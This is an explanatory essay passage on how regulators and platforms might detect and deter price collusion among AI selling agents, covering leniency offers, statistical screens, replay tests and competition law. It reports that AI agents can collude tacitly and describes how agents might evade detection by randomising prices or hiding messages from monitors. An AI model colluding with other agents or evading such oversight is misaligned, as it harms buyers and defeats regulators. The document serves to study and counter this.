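Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first cartel member that reports the others. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The offer makes members distrust one another, since anyone who expects a partner to confess has a reason to confess first.

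Idowu and colleagues propose similar offers for AI agents. The first agent to leave a cartel and hand over its records would escape punishment, and agents that reported later would get smaller reductions in their penalties. A platform could also pay a bounty to agents that report suspicious behaviour by others, or run agents whose only task is to look for it.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a rule by Banerjee (2023) that works through prices instead of confessions. To remove the fear of retaliation, the platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, but only if the other sellers respond with cuts. If the rule works, every seller quickly cuts prices and the platform never has to pay. But two sellers could stage a price war and share the money. Where confessions are rewarded, agents could similarly take turns colluding and confessing.

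Leniency can't work if one principal owns all the agents. In the earlier example, a principal with two colluding agents faces a 5% chance each month of paying two $200,000 fines, an expected loss of $20,000. If one agent confesses, she is certain to pay the other's $200,000 fine, so no sensible owner would instruct her agents to report each other.

Agents that share a model but serve different principals are a harder case. Suppose each copy assumes the other will make the same choice. If both stay silent, each expects to lose $10,000 this month. If both confess, each has an even chance of coming second and paying $200,000, so silence looks better. But a copy that fears its partner will confess should hurry to confess first. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment, which suggests that copies don't reliably protect each other.

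Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can take part in tacit collusion without any internal state that amounts to knowing about it, so it may have nothing to confess. An agent's confession is also weak evidence, since the DeepSeek sellers in Lee's experiment described their prices as tacit collusion even after competition had pushed them down. Any reward for reports also encourages false reports against honest competitors.

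### Screening prices and bids

Without confessions, an authority has to look for suspicious patterns. Common ones include prices that stop varying, bidders who take turns winning, and rivals that change prices or quantities at the same time. Idowu and colleagues cite studies of public procurement in which machine-learning programs could distinguish cartel bids from competitive ones, sometimes when only a few bidders had colluded.

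Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms if cartels are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 markets contain a cartel, and a screen flags 90% of these but also 5% of the honest markets. It then flags 90 cartels and 495 honest markets, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. If every flagged market goes through a second, independent test that is equally accurate, 81 cartels and about 25 honest markets remain, and 77% of the alarms are correct.

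False alarms may be more common among AI sellers, because agents that share a model and face the same costs will often change prices together without coordinating. If fines are automatic, an honest seller with a 0.5% chance each month of wrongly receiving a $200,000 fine loses $1,000 a month on average. A stricter standard of proof protects her but also makes real cartels less likely to be caught, so the fine has to be larger to deter them.

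An investigator can rerun an AI agent on its past data, insert a price cut by a rival and see whether the agent retaliates, which she can't do with a human manager. She needs the agent's exact model, prompt and memory, so the platform has to require sellers to keep records of them. A test for retaliation will miss high prices that persist through inertia.

Agents may also learn to avoid detection, for instance by adding random variation to their prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fixed the thresholds for sanctions before their experiment and acknowledge that firms might learn to game them. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits as well as those triggered by a screen, so that agents can't predict when they will be checked. Reading the agents' messages is of limited use because agents can hide some of them.

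Even proven coordination may not hurt buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies programs that choose both prices and advertising bids. If shoppers find it hard to search, these programs can learn to bid less for advertising, and the savings lead to prices below the competitive level. Data from Amazon fit this prediction. Investigators should therefore check what buyers pay before breaking up a pattern that looks like collusion.

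### What competition law requires

Most competition law depends on proof of an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but rivals that independently settle on the same high price don't violate it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that the algorithmic pricing cases in American courts so far all fit this pattern. It also analyses Q-learning sellers that lock in high prices even though each runs its own program and sees only its own profits and public prices. A court would struggle to find an agreement among such sellers.

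Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reaches somewhat further, because it also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. But the firms must still have some contact with each other, and a firm may lawfully adapt to the prices it observes.

Shared pricing software can supply that contact. In the Eturas case of 2016, an online booking system told Lithuanian travel agencies that it was capping their discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in collusion, unless they had distanced themselves from it. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, because landlords were sharing confidential data through it. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current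 confidential data to recommend rents.

Using the same software isn't enough to violate antitrust law. In 2025, an American appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program, because the licences left each hotel free to set its own prices. Rival sellers that use the same language model through separate accounts seem to be in a similar position, as long as the model's provider doesn't pass information between them.

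Firms usually can't escape responsibility by blaming their software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside adviser working under the firm's control, so the firm is responsible for what it does. The US Federal Trade Commission has said that price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing. A firm could therefore face a case if its agent agrees on a price floor with a rival's agent, even if no human asked for the deal. A US criminal case would be harder because prosecutors have to prove intent. If both agents belong to one firm, competition law generally treats them as a single participant, which can't conspire with itself. Bidding under several names may still be fraud, though.

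American states have begun to add their own rules. A California law passed in 2025 covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data, public or not. It prohibits using them as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt the recommended prices, and makes it easier to bring a case to court. A New York law from the same year applies only to rents and treats landlords as colluding if they knowingly or recklessly follow recommendations from software that combines data from several owners.

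Senator Amy Klobuchar's federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024, would have banned pricing algorithms that use or have learned from competitors' nonpublic data. Chica and colleagues object that it wouldn't have covered programs like theirs, which learn to collude from public prices alone. California's law doesn't cover such programs either if each seller runs its own and nobody has conspired or coerced anyone. A marketplace that hosts these sellers can still give cheaper offers more visibility, because it doesn't need proof of an agreement to do so.
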